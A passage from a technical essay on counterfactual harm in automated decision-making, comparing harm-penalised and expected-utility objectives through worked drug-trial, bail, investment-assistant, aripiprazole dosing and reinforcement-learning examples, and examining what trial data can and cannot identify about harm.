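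How much a given weight reduces helpfulness also depends on whether the objective counts the people harmed or measures how much they lose. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) applies a counting rule to an invented tuberculosis trial. Without treatment, one sixth of patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. With strong antibiotics, nobody dies within the year. Half recover with some side effects, and the other half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which is ranked as worse than latent infection but better than death.

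Their rule gives the drug if the share of patients who benefit is at least w times the share harmed. The trial results are compatible with any harmed share from one third to one half. At w = 1, the rule gives the drug. Between 1 and 2, the trial results don't determine what the rule does. Above 2, the rule always withholds the drug, and one sixth of the patients die within a year as a result. The rule gives saving one person's life no more weight than sparing another person a worse form of infection.

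Measuring the losses instead of counting them changes the decision. Sawant and Stensrud also give an illustrative utility scale, with 0 for death, 3 for extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 5 for latent infection and 9 for recovery with side effects. On this scale, the antibiotics raise expected utility from about 4.17 to 6. Each harmed patient loses 2, so the expected harm is at most 1. Harm-penalised utility with λ = 1.5 favours the antibiotics because the gain of 1.83 exceeds the largest possible penalty of 1.5. The counting rule with the same exchange rate, w = 2.5, leaves everyone untreated.

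Li and colleagues subtract β times the share of people harmed from each outcome. At the second point in time, surgery gives their four patients a total outcome of 12, compared with 11 for medication, but leaves half of them worse off than medication would. The penalised total for surgery is 12 − 4 × 0.5β = 12 − 2β, so a system with β above 0.5 gives up the extra unit and chooses medication.

Theorem 2 does not cover counting penalties, because it concerns the expected size of the loss. For example, two actions could have the same expected utility, where the first takes 1 unit each from 10% of people and the second takes 50 units each from 1%. A counting penalty is lower for the second action because fewer people lose, although the second action's expected harm is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the first. The second action is strictly harmful by Richens and colleagues' definition. When the only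 outcomes are life and death, counting penalties agree with penalties on expected harm.

### Recomputing the penalty after a shift

Theorem 2 assumes that the system computes harm from the causal model of its current environment. Within any single environment, harm is a fixed function of the context, the action and the outcome, so harm-penalised utility is a factual objective. In the original drug world, a death after treatment 2 has a harm of 0.5. With λ = 2, it scores 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1, and every other outcome keeps its utility. The designer who scored such deaths as −1 used this same objective, which leads to the wrong treatment after the swap. A system that recomputes harm moves the penalty to deaths after treatment 1 and gives treatment 2 instead.

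Developers using the training method of Li and colleagues could leave the penalty fixed by accident. The method estimates the harm rate for each recorded decision, subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome, and trains a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the adjusted data. If developers reused the same penalties after an outcome shift, their objective would be factual, and Theorem 4 would apply to it.

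Recomputing the penalty requires knowledge that outcome data generally don't supply, as Koch and Imai show for objectives of this kind. A cautious system could assume the greatest harm consistent with the outcome statistics, which is 0.2 in the drug example. Both drugs then score 0.8 − 0.2λ, and the system withholds them if λ exceeds 1.5. A system with full knowledge of the original world would give treatment 1 at any λ, and if only treatment 2 were available, it would give that up to λ = 3. At λ = 2, the cautious system loses 30 survivors per 100 patients, as many as the always-default objective.

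Ben-Michael and colleagues find the same problem in an invented example where the effects of treatment vary with one patient characteristic. One of their policies, which minimises the worst possible loss compared with treating nobody, withholds treatment from many patients whom a fully informed policy would treat. They call it overly cautious. Another minimises the worst possible shortfall from the fully informed policy, and its treatment thresholds are close to the best ones. In the drug example, this second policy amounts to assuming a harm of 0.1, halfway between the lowest and highest possible values, so it treats patients up to λ = 3. It still can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

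## What data can and cannot show about harm

The cautious policies of Ben-Michael and colleagues are based on survival rates, so they can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. A larger trial would estimate those rates more precisely, but it would not supply the causal model that Theorem 2 assumes.

### The range that a perfect trial leaves open

Let the survival rate be p₀ without treatment and pₐ under treatment a. If only survival matters, the harm of the treatment is the share of patients who would live without it but die with it.

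All of these patients belong to the share p₀ who would live untreated. They also all belong to the share 1 − pₐ who die under treatment. The harm therefore can't exceed the smaller of the two shares. There is also a lower limit. Of the patients who would live untreated, at most a share pₐ of the population can also live under treatment, and any others must die from it. So

max(0, p₀ − pₐ) ≤ harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − pₐ).

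*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that these bounds are the tightest possible. For every value between them, some population with that level of harm would produce the same trial results.

Both drugs in the opening example have p₀ = 0.5 and pₐ = 0.8, so the bounds put the probability of harm between 0 and 0.2 for each. A harm-penalising system will therefore give both drugs the same penalty, no matter how it calculates the penalty from that range. The system has a suitable objective but lacks the information to apply it, and it fails when the two drugs' mechanisms are swapped, just as a system with a factual objective does.

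A trial can prove that a treatment harms patients only if the treatment lowers survival, because otherwise the lower bound on the share harmed is zero. Suppose the allergy to treatment 2 spreads to 60% of patients. Survival under the drug drops to 40%, compared with 50% without it, so at least 10% of all patients would have lived untreated but die on the drug. A system that relearns the survival rates would stop prescribing it, provided that it can leave patients untreated. When there are only two possible outcomes, trial data therefore can't prove that such a system harms anyone, even if it does.

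When a trial has more than two possible outcomes, it can prove harm even if the average outcome is no worse. In Sawant and Stensrud's hypothetical tuberculosis trials, weak antibiotics fully cure one sixth of patients and leave five sixths with a drug-resistant infection. Without treatment, one sixth die and five sixths keep a latent infection, which is better than a resistant one. If utility is the outcome's rank from 1 (death) to 6 (full cure), both options average 3.5. But at least two thirds of patients must be in both groups of five sixths, meaning they would have a resistant infection if treated and a latent one if not. Weak antibiotics make these patients worse off, yet a maximiser of expected utility is indifferent between the two options.

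### Objectives that data can evaluate

Koch and Imai prove exactly which objectives a designer can evaluate with data of this kind. They express objectives as losses and assume that the data give the outcome statistics of every option in every context. The data then determine the difference in average loss between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. The sum may also include a term that combines potential outcomes in any way, as long as it doesn't depend on the decision, because such a term cancels when one compares policies.

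Additivity is enough because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each average depends on the outcome statistics of only one option.

The two-by-two table of potential outcomes shows why it is also necessary, at least for two options and two outcomes. Let s(y₀, yₐ) be the loss from treating a patient with those potential outcomes, minus the loss from not treating the same patient. If s is a sum of a term in y₀ and a term in yₐ, then

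s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1),

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the two sides differ, moving φ between the cells of the table leaves the trial results as they were but changes the average of s by φ times the gap between the two sides. No trial can determine an average that varies in this way.

Counterfactual harm fails this test. The harm to a patient is

Y₀ × (1 − Yₐ) = Y₀ − Y₀Yₐ,

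which is 1 for someone who would live untreated and die treated, and 0 for everyone else. The left side of the equation is then 1 and the right side 0. A trial determines the average of Y₀ but not the average of the product Y₀Yₐ. For harm-penalised utility as a whole, the gap between the two sides is λ, so data can evaluate the objective only if λ = 0, as in plain expected utility. Koch and Imai reach the same conclusion about losses that express "do no harm": such a loss is additive only if killing a patient counts exactly as much as failing to save one.

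They also prove that with only two options, every additive loss ranks policies in the same order as some factual objective. So a designer who is choosing between treating and not treating, and requires an objective that data can evaluate, gains nothing from using counterfactuals. Counterfactuals can matter with three or more options, where an additive loss can, for example, give a decision extra credit if few of the alternatives would have succeeded.

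Designers can check for additivity before they collect any data. Using Koch and Imai's method, they list the loss for every combination of decision and potential outcomes, and test whether a set of linear equations has a solution.

### The price of assuming the worst

The policy that Ben-Michael and colleagues call overly cautious assumes the greatest harm that the data allow. If treatment itself costs nothing and λ is positive, their formulas for it reduce to a simple rule:

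- If p₀ + pₐ is below 1, treat when the treatment multiplies the survival rate by at least 1 + λ.
- Otherwise, treat when it divides the death rate by at least 1 + λ.

Both drugs in the example cut the death rate from 50% to 20%, a factor of 2.5, which again gives a limit of λ = 1.5. Above this limit, the policy rejects even treatment 1, which is harmless.

This caution makes little difference when almost everyone would die untreated. If a drug raises survival from 1% to 50%, it can harm at most 1% of patients, and the policy prescribes it for λ up to 49. Preventive treatments fare much worse. A drug that raises survival from 99% to 99.5% only halves the death rate, so the policy withholds it as soon as λ exceeds 1, and 5 more patients per 1,000 die.

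The less cautious policy of Ben-Michael and colleagues requires a factor of only 1 + λ/2. But a bigger sample can't make up for the missing information under either policy. In simulated trials with 100 to 10,000 patients, the less cautious policy's shortfall from a fully informed one kept shrinking as the trials grew if harm and benefit had equal weights, but shrank and then levelled off if the weights were unequal.

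Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied their method to data from 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. Doctors did not assign the procedure at random, so the analysis assumes that the recorded patient characteristics account for their choices. On that assumption, the procedure raised 30-day mortality by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. By the lower bound, if every patient had the procedure, at least about 4.5% of them would die within 30 days because of it.

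The procedure may still save some patients, because it can lead to life-saving treatment. The researchers looked for rules that use up to ten clinical variables to identify suitable patients. They varied the weight of causing a death from half to twice the weight of failing to prevent one.

| Policy | Largest possible share harmed | Largest possible share it fails to save |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for almost everyone | 30% | almost none |
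| Equal weights | 6% | just over 18% |
| Procedure for almost no one | almost none | 25% |

The policy with equal weights had the lowest estimated mortality of the three. Moving from that policy to almost never using the procedure reduces the largest possible harm by 6 percentage points but raises expected deaths. The table can't show how much actual harm this prevents, because 6% is only an upper bound.

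### What observing more about patients changes

If doctors can observe a relevant characteristic, they can apply the bounds within each group and average the results, which often narrows the range.

Suppose doctors in the drug example can observe who is robust to the disease. A death under treatment is a harm only if the patient was robust, because robust patients always survive untreated and the others always die. A trial that records robustness therefore determines the exact harm of each drug, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

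Observing robustness also improves decisions. All robust patients survive with treatment 1 or no treatment, but treatment 2 would kill 20% of them. Among patients who are not robust, treatment 1 saves 60% and treatment 2 saves 80%. A system that maximises survival, with no penalty for harm, gives treatment 2 only to those patients. Overall survival rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, and the system harms nobody.

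A less reliable test helps too. Suppose a blood marker divides patients into two equal groups, and 90% of patients in the first group are robust, compared with 10% in the second. In the first group, 90% survive untreated and 80% survive under treatment 2, so the treatment harms between 10% and 20% of them. In the second group, it harms between 0% and 10%. Across all patients, it therefore harms between 5% and 15%.

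| What doctors observe | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 | Survival under a plain maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 80% |
| The blood marker | 0 to 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 88% |
| Robustness itself | 0 | 0.1 | 90% |

With the marker, a system that assumes the worst can now distinguish the two treatments. If it has to give everyone the same one, it chooses treatment 1 at any positive λ. A plain maximiser gives treatment 1 to the mostly robust group and treatment 2 to the other group. This policy harms 1% of all patients, although the trial data are consistent with harm to as many as 7%.

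Kallus proves that data can determine the share of people harmed by switching everyone from one option to another only if, in practically every group with the same observed characteristics, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options. In a simulation, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 when those characteristics predicted nothing. The range narrowed towards 0.25 as they became more predictive.

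Kallus also applied the bounds to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average rate of re-employment, so a policymaker might approve it. Without using data on individual characteristics, the lower bound on the share of people harmed by this switch was zero.

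The recorded characteristics were only weakly informative, but including them raised both the lower bound and its confidence limit above zero. So some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling. Likewise, for each kind of counselling, some people would have found work on standard benefits but not with that counselling. The data don't identify these people individually. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average outcome gets worse, since the lower bound consists entirely of their average losses.

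A policy that gives each group its best option on average leaves no group worse off on average. Kallus proves that the lower bound on harm from such a policy is always zero, but the upper bound usually is not. Observing more about people therefore reduces the harm that a maximiser might do, but rarely rules it out.

An outcome shift can also make a characteristic less informative. If a new strain of the disease kills some robust patients, their outcome without treatment is no longer certain, and the trial again gives only a range for the harm of treatment 2.

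### Assumptions that narrow the range

A designer who can't collect more informative data can make stronger assumptions instead. The strongest common one is monotonicity, which in the drug example means that treatment never kills anyone who would have lived untreated. Koch and Imai prove that if there are only two outcomes, monotonicity makes every loss additive, so a designer can evaluate any objective from data. But in the drug example, monotonicity amounts to assuming that the harm is zero. The trial results can't show whether that is correct, because they are the same for treatment 1, where the assumption is true, and treatment 2, where it is false.

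Monotonicity is more useful when the default is the option with the better outcomes. For example, Koch and Imai's judge might assume monotonicity in the sense that supervision never leads someone to offend who would not have offended after release. The share of arrestees who would offend after release but not under supervision then equals the offending rate after release minus the rate under supervision, which researchers can estimate from data.

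Data can refute monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment harms no one, but cannot confirm it. Kallus refutes it for the French counselling programmes by showing that the lower bound on the fraction of people harmed is above zero. If a treatment raises survival in every observed group, monotonicity may be true, or the treatment may kill some people in each group and save more.

A weaker assumption concerns the correlation between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment. In the drug example, this correlation can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. It is 0.5 for treatment 1 and 0 for treatment 2, and knowing it is enough to calculate the harm. For outcomes on a continuous scale, modellers often assume a rank correlation instead, which describes how far the people who do best under one action would also do best under the other. They can model it with a copula, a formula that combines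 separate distributions into a joint one.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, assume only that the correlation is not negative within groups of similar people. The upper bound on harm is then p₀ × (1 − pₐ). In the drug example, the bound falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so a system that assumes the worst case uses the drugs up to λ = 3. They argue that the assumption is reasonable in medicine because a patient's general health affects both outcomes.

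There could be exceptions if, for example, a strong immune system both defeats the disease and triggers the allergic reaction. If only robust patients are allergic, the harm of treatment 2 is 0.2, twice the supposed maximum. The trial could not reveal the mistake, because the product is never below the lower bound on harm. Researchers could detect it only by observing a new characteristic which showed that people who do well untreated tend to do badly when treated.

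Li, Zheng and colleagues use the bounds to train policies that maximise the total outcome while keeping the largest possible harm below a limit. They took the characteristics of real people from two data sets and simulated both potential outcomes for each person, so that they could count the people harmed. The simulated treatment would harm 65 of the 672 participants in a programme of home visits for infants and 252 of the 2,570 people in a study of job training. The limits were 13 and 50 people, respectively. The table shows averages over repeated runs with no treatment cost, and the gain is the net number of extra good outcomes compared with treating nobody.

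| Policy | Infants: gain | Infants: harmed | Jobs: gain | Jobs: harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on harm | 158 | 19 | 584 | 114 |
| Limit, with the correlation assumption | 84 | 10 | 237 | 43 |
| Limit, without the assumption | 49 | 6 | 114 | 17 |

Both limited policies met the limits on average, but the policy without the assumption gave up about 70% of the gain in the infant data and 80% in the job data, while the policy with it gave up about 47% and 59%. The simulation suited the assumption because it drew the two potential outcomes independently for people with the same characteristics, which makes the product equal to the true harm rather than just an upper bound. If the two outcomes were negatively correlated in reality, a policy could exceed its limit without anyone noticing.

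The study also tested an objective that counts good outcomes only among people who receive the treatment. An advertiser has this objective if it earns money only when someone sees an advertisement and then buys. When there was no limit on harm, maximising this objective harmed 64 of the 65 people at risk in the infant data and 251 of the 252 in the job data.

If we assume that a person's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, we can calculate harm exactly. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, make this assumption in an invented example about bail. If a judge releases arrestees without conditions, 5/6 of them avoid rearrest before trial. If the judge demands cash bail, 6/7 do. Under independence, cash bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of arrestees and causes it for about 12%. A judge who gives twice as much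 weight to the rearrests bail causes as to those it prevents would therefore release arrestees without conditions.

Without the independence assumption, the two rearrest rates show only that cash bail causes rearrest for between 0 and 14% of arrestees. The same judge should demand bail if the true share is below about 2.4%, and release people without it if the share is higher. The choice therefore depends on the kind of assumption that Sawant and Stensrud call "in-principle untestable". They treat reliance on such assumptions as an objection to the counterfactual definition of harm.

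## Numerical models of investment, drug dosing and treatment over time

The judge in the bail example has to assume something about how one person's outcomes under two decisions are related. The same kind of assumption is needed when outcomes are sums of money or symptom scores. Richens and colleagues model an investment decision and the choice of a drug dose, and Li and colleagues train policies that treat simulated patients over many time steps. These models can be used to calculate how much harm a penalty prevents, how much benefit is lost, and how far both figures depend on the assumption.

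### An assistant that manages an investment

Alice has put $80 into the stock market. Her payout follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, so it falls below zero about 16% of the time. The default action is to leave the investment alone. Her AI assistant can instead do one of three things:

- multiply the investment by a factor K between 0 and 20, which turns a payout of Y into KY
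- make a clever trade that adds $10 to the payout for certain
- cancel the investment and return the $80.

| Option | Mean payout | Variance | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | 4,000,000 | $158 |
| Add $10 | $110 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Cancel | $80 | 0 | $51 |

Multiplying by 20 harms Alice when her payout would have been negative, because she then loses 20 times as much. Cancelling harms her whenever the market would have paid more than $80. The trade never harms her, since she always ends up $10 ahead of the default.

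An assistant that maximises the expected payout multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant maximises the mean minus β times the variance. For most values of β, its best multiple is K = 1/(200β), which scores 1/(4β). The trade scores 110 − 10,000β and cancelling scores 80. As β rises, the assistant chooses smaller multiples until β = 0.003125, where K is still 1.6. It then switches from enlarging the investment by 60% to cancelling it.

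The assistant never makes the trade. Below β = 0.003, enlarging the investment scores higher than the trade, and above 0.003 cancelling does. At 0.003, the trade and cancelling both score 80, and the best multiple of the investment scores 83.3. The trade scores poorly because the assistant deducts 10,000β for market swings that Alice chose to accept and would have faced anyway. It deducts this because the variance is the same whether the assistant or the market caused it.

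The harm-averse assistant maximises the mean minus λ times the expected harm, where harm is measured against leaving the investment alone. The trade causes no harm, so it scores 110 for any λ. Multiplying the investment by 20 scores 2,000 − 158λ, so the assistant chooses this when λ is below about 11.9 and makes the trade when λ is above that. It never cancels the investment.

In this example, a harm-averse assistant with λ = 10, which requires at least $11 of benefit for each extra dollar of harm, behaves exactly like one that ignores harm. Multiplying by 20 has an expected benefit of $2,058, about 13 times its expected harm. The harm penalty protects Alice from uncompensated harm, but she could still lose thousands of dollars.

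The contrast between the two cautious assistants also depends on details of the example. If the guaranteed gain were above $11.25, the risk-averse assistant would make the trade for some values of β. It would also make the trade if it could combine the trade with a multiple, because a guaranteed extra $10 adds nothing to the variance.

A bigger problem is that multiplying the investment by 20 requires no more money from Alice, even though cancelling it returns her $80 stake. If she had to put in another $80 for each extra unit, each unit would bring an average profit of only $20. The risk-averse assistant would then make the trade for any β between about 0.0004 and 0.0026, and the harm-averse one would switch to it at λ = 0.63 instead of 11.9. The example proves that variance and harm are different quantities, but it doesn't establish that ordinary risk aversion would make an investment assistant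 refuse free money.

### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

The second model uses clinical data. Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, combined five randomised trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, in schizoaffective patients. The trials measured symptoms on a scale of 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7. For a dose of a milligrams a day, the average improvement over placebo is

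0.937a − 1.156f(a),

where, for doses up to 30 mg,

f(a) = [a³ − 1.5 · max(0, a − 10)³] / 900.

The curve rises steeply at first, then flattens and peaks at 10.4 points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 13.3) at a dose of 19.3 mg. A dose of about 10.4 mg is enough for 80% of the maximum effect.

Richens and colleagues take the improvement in symptoms as the patient's utility and a dose of zero as the default action. They treat the two coefficients as random, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10, and assume that they are independent. The dose-dependent part of the outcome then has a standard deviation of

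g(a) = √(0.03a² + 0.10f(a)²),

which is zero without treatment and grows with the dose. The model also has residual noise, but a patient's residual is the same at every dose and cancels in the comparison with placebo.

Expected harm has a closed formula in this model. Let ΔU be the average gain over the default and Δσ the difference in standard deviation between the two actions. Then

E[h | a] = |Δσ|/√(2π) · exp(−ΔU²/(2Δσ²)) + (ΔU/2) · [erf(ΔU/(√2 · |Δσ|)) − 1],

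where erf is the error function, which gives areas under the normal curve. One noise term drives both of a patient's potential outcomes, so the difference between them follows a normal distribution with mean ΔU and standard deviation |Δσ|. The formula averages the losses over the part of that distribution below zero.

At 19.3 mg, ΔU is 10.40 and Δσ is 3.95. About 0.4% of patients do worse than on placebo, and the expected harm is 0.005 points. The table gives the results for lower doses.

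| Dose (mg a day) | Chosen because | Expected gain | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 | best average effect | 10.40 | 0.0053 |
| 18.7 | best with λ = 10 | 10.39 | 0.0034 |
| 17.3 | best with λ = 100 | 10.31 | 0.0012 |
| 16.3 | 2% below the best effect | 10.19 | 0.0005 |

Richens and colleagues emphasise that lowering the dose from 19.3 to 16.3 mg reduces harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by 2%. They conclude that maximising expected utility while ignoring harm will often lead to extreme harm. In this model, though, harm is tiny at every dose in the table. The lower dose gives up 0.21 points of average improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm, or about 44 points of improvement for each point of harm avoided.

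The variances in Crippa and Orsini, 0.03 and 0.10, measure uncertainty in the estimated coefficients of the average curve, not differences between patients. The harm calculated from them therefore reflects the chance that the drug is worse than placebo on average, which more trials would reduce. The errors in the two coefficients also offset each other, with a covariance of −0.05, but the independence assumption ignores this. Including the covariance makes the harm at 19.3 mg practically zero.

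Individual patients vary far more than this. Within the trial groups, the standard deviation of the change in symptoms was between 18 and 29 points. Suppose it is 24 points both with and without the drug. The trials are compatible with each patient's two outcomes being independent, in which case 38% of patients would do worse on 19.3 mg than on placebo and the expected harm would be about 9 points. They are also compatible with the two outcomes being perfectly correlated, in which case nobody would do worse.

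These figures also remove the reason for a lower dose. The dosing model favours a lower dose because its noise grows with the dose, but the variation between patients in the five trials does not consistently grow with the dose. If the variation and the correlation between outcomes are the same at every dose above zero, the dose with the highest average effect does the least harm of these doses, unless none of them does any. A harm-averse doctor would then prescribe either that dose, 19.3 mg, or no drug. With independent outcomes, leaving patients untreated scores higher once λ exceeds about 1.2. The model is useful for demonstrating the method, but it is poor evidence of how much harm aripiprazole does.

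### The same dose after a shift

Richens and colleagues also use the dosing model to show how a sensible factual objective can become harmful. They again use a risk-averse objective, the average effect minus β times the variance. In the original model the variance grows with the dose, so a risk-averse system prescribes lower doses and causes less harm.

The paper then describes a hypothetical shift that adds a noise term, η(10 − 0.5a), where η follows a standard normal distribution. Outcomes now vary widely among untreated patients, and the extra variation shrinks as the dose increases and vanishes at 20 mg. The average effect of each dose stays the same, so a system that maximises it still prescribes 19.3 mg.

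The total variance is now lowest at about 16.7 mg, so a risk-averse system prescribes a dose between 16.7 and 19.3 mg, depending on β. Richens and colleagues say it is "simple to check" that this lower dose is less effective and more harmful than 19.3 mg for every positive β, which would make the objective strictly harmful.

The lower dose of 16.7 mg is less effective, with an average gain of 10.25 points. Whether it is more harmful depends on how the new noise relates to the old.

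Suppose first that η has the same value whichever dose the patient takes, as the equation suggests. A patient with a high η would do very well untreated, and 19.3 mg removes nearly all of that advantage. The difference between the patient's outcomes on the drug and on placebo then has a standard deviation of √(g(a)² + 0.25a²), which is 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and 9.0 points at 16.7 mg, so the larger dose does more harm.

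Alternatively, a single noise term could drive all the dose-dependent variation, as the closed formula requires. Its standard deviation is 10 without treatment and s(a) = √(g(a)² + (10 − 0.5a)²) at dose a. Patients who would do well untreated would then also do well on the drug. The difference between a patient's treated and untreated outcomes has a standard deviation of 10 − s(a), which is 6.0 points at 19.3 mg and 6.4 at 16.7 mg. The smaller dose therefore does more harm.

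| Assumption about the noise | Harm at 19.3 mg | Harm at 16.7 mg | Best dose with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η is separate | 0.88 | 0.56 | about 2.5 mg |
| One term drives all of it | 0.10 | 0.14 | about 26 mg |

Richens and colleagues' claim holds with a single noise term, but with a separate η the risk-averse system gives up some effect in return for less harm, so its choice is not strictly harmful for any β. This distinction did not matter in the original model, because patients on placebo had no dose-dependent noise. The shift gives them some, so it matters whether the same noise affects them on the drug.

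No trial can show which assumption holds, because the outcome at each dose follows the same normal distribution under both. This doesn't affect the theorem that every factual objective turns strictly harmful after some shift, but the example meant to illustrate it works only under an assumption that the shifted equation doesn't state.

The last column of the table shows a greater difficulty for the proposed remedy, because the dose depends on which assumption is made. A system that maximises harm-penalised utility with λ = 100 should prescribe about 2.5 mg under one assumption and 26 mg under the other, with average gains of 2.3 and 9.7 points respectively. Theorem 2 guarantees that each dose is free of needless harm if its assumption is true, but someone has to choose the assumption before the system can set a dose.

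### Treating patients over time

Li and colleagues leave this choice to the analyst and build a training method around it. In their example of four patients, surgery followed by medication has a harm rate of 1/4, averaged over the two time points. So even under this safer plan, two of the four patients do worse at the first time point, after surgery, than they would have on medication.

Their two-stage method works on recorded data. Each entry contains a patient's state, the action taken, the outcome and the next state.

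In the first stage, the analyst picks a reference action, such as medication, and estimates the mean and standard deviation of the outcome for each state and action. One regression gives the means, and a second regression, on the squared errors of the first, gives the variances. Write r and σ for the mean and standard deviation under the action taken, and r′ and σ′ for those under the reference action. The estimated harm rate is

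HR = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and ρ is the correlation between the patient's two potential outcomes. The method then subtracts β times this rate from each recorded outcome.

The second stage is fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action in each state. It starts with a rough guess, often zero everywhere. In each round it adds the adjusted outcome of a recorded step to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and fits a new value function to these sums. After enough rounds, the policy takes the action with the highest value. The first stage changes only the data, so developers can also use it with other reinforcement learning algorithms.

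The formula for the harm rate assumes a copula. Data provide the separate distributions of outcomes under surgery and medication, and the copula specifies how the two outcomes are related in the same patient. Li and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, which makes two normally distributed outcomes jointly normal with correlation ρ.

Suppose outcomes are 1 point better on average with surgery than with medication, and the standard deviation is 2 under both treatments. Surgery then harms 36% of patients if ρ = 0, 31% if ρ = 0.5, 13% if ρ = 0.9 and nobody if ρ = 1. With β = 3, a system making a single decision would choose medication at ρ = 0, where the penalty of 1.09 points exceeds the average benefit, and surgery at ρ = 0.5, where the penalty is 0.93.

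Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't identify ρ, and they recommend varying it over a plausible range to see whether the conclusions hold. They also point out that a model with one shared noise term amounts to ρ = 1, which the closed formula for the dosing model assumes. In the shifted dosing model with a separate η, the correlation between the dose-dependent parts of the outcomes on placebo and on 19.3 mg is only about 0.09.

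A theorem bounds how far the method's learned policy falls short of the best one. The bound has three parts: the error in the estimated harm rates, the error from fitting values to limited data, and the effect of the initial guess, which fades with each round. But the theorem assumes that the estimated harm rates are close to the true ones, which more data will ensure only if the copula and ρ are right.

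#### Results in simulation

The simulations have 1,000 patients and 20 time steps. In the simpler of two versions, a number X describes a patient's state. Treatment changes the immediate outcome by −0.6X and raises the next state by 0.3. The table shows the discounted outcome and the average size of the harm for different penalties.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 2.304 | 0.126 |
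| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

A small penalty works well here, cutting harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. Raising the penalty from β = 0.5 to β = 0.9 leaves harm unchanged but lowers the outcome by more than 40%, to well below what random actions achieve. Li and colleagues say that their main comparison uses β = 0.5 and that the outcome is only slightly below the best, but the detailed figures they give for this comparison are those for β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, the policy loses a quarter of the outcome. In the second version, with curved relationships, a penalty of 0.9 reduces harm from 0.096 to 0.035 and the outcome from 3.78 to 3.38.

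Harm is hard to detect when allergic patients are hidden among others who look the same, but these simulations include no such patients. They set ρ = 1 and give treated and untreated outcomes the same amount of noise, so the effect of treatment depends only on the patient's state. In the simpler version, treatment makes everyone with a positive X worse off at that step and nobody with a negative X. Ordinary average effects would therefore reveal all the harm.

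The simulations also show a limitation of the definition, which compares outcomes one step at a time. Treating a patient with a small positive X lowers the outcome now but moves the patient to a higher state, where later outcomes without treatment are better. The method penalises this as harm even if the patient gains overall. It does not penalise an action that helps today but leaves the patient worse off next year.

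#### Results for HIV treatment

Li and colleagues also tested the method on HIV treatment, using five years of monthly records for 8,916 synthetic patients, which another team had generated for research on reinforcement learning. One of the four possible drug combinations serves as the reference. A policy that ignores harm has an average outcome of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 0.268. The treatments in the records have an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383. Each cell of the next table gives the outcome and then the harm rate of a policy trained with a penalty.

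| Assumed correlation | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 5.32, 0.122 | 5.11, 0.081 | 5.10, 0.065 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 5.32, 0.126 | 5.09, 0.109 | 4.90, 0.065 |
| ρ = 1 | 5.70, 0.130 | 5.25, 0.113 | 5.07, 0.077 |

With β = 7, the policies reduce the estimated harm rate by 71% to 76% and lose 16% to 19% of the outcome. They still do much better on both measures than the recorded treatments. The results look similar for all three correlations, so the choice of ρ seems to matter little here.

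The comparison can't show how sensitive the estimates are to ρ. The harm rate of a fixed policy should change with ρ, because ρ appears in the formula, but the published results give the policy that ignores harm a rate of exactly 0.268 at all three values of ρ. The rates for random and recorded treatment don't change either.

The evaluation averages estimated harm rates over recorded months, giving extra weight to those in which the actual treatment matched the policy's choice. The rates come from the same kind of formula that supplied the penalty during training, and this test, too, does not count harmed patients. It therefore shows that the algorithm can lower the quantity it was trained to lower, but not that fewer patients would come to harm.

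None of these experiments changes the environment after training, and the method assumes that the rules linking states, actions and outcomes stay fixed throughout the data. After an outcome shift, developers could collect new records and run both stages again. The first stage would detect any change in the means and standard deviations, but ρ would keep the value the analyst had set. If the shift changed only the correlation between potential outcomes, the new data would lead to the same penalties and the same policy, even if the number of people harmed had changed.

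## Disputes about what counts as harm

Some statisticians would deny that such a shift changes how much harm a treatment does. They define harm by averages, so a treatment that leads to the same outcomes at the same rates is as harmful as before. Under their definition, a system that maximises expected utility can also be harmless in every environment.

### Harm as a worse average

Sawant and Stensrud call this interventionist harm, a term from earlier work by Sarvet and Stensrud. An action does interventionist harm if its expected utility is below that of the baseline:

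E[U | a, x] < E[U | ā, x].

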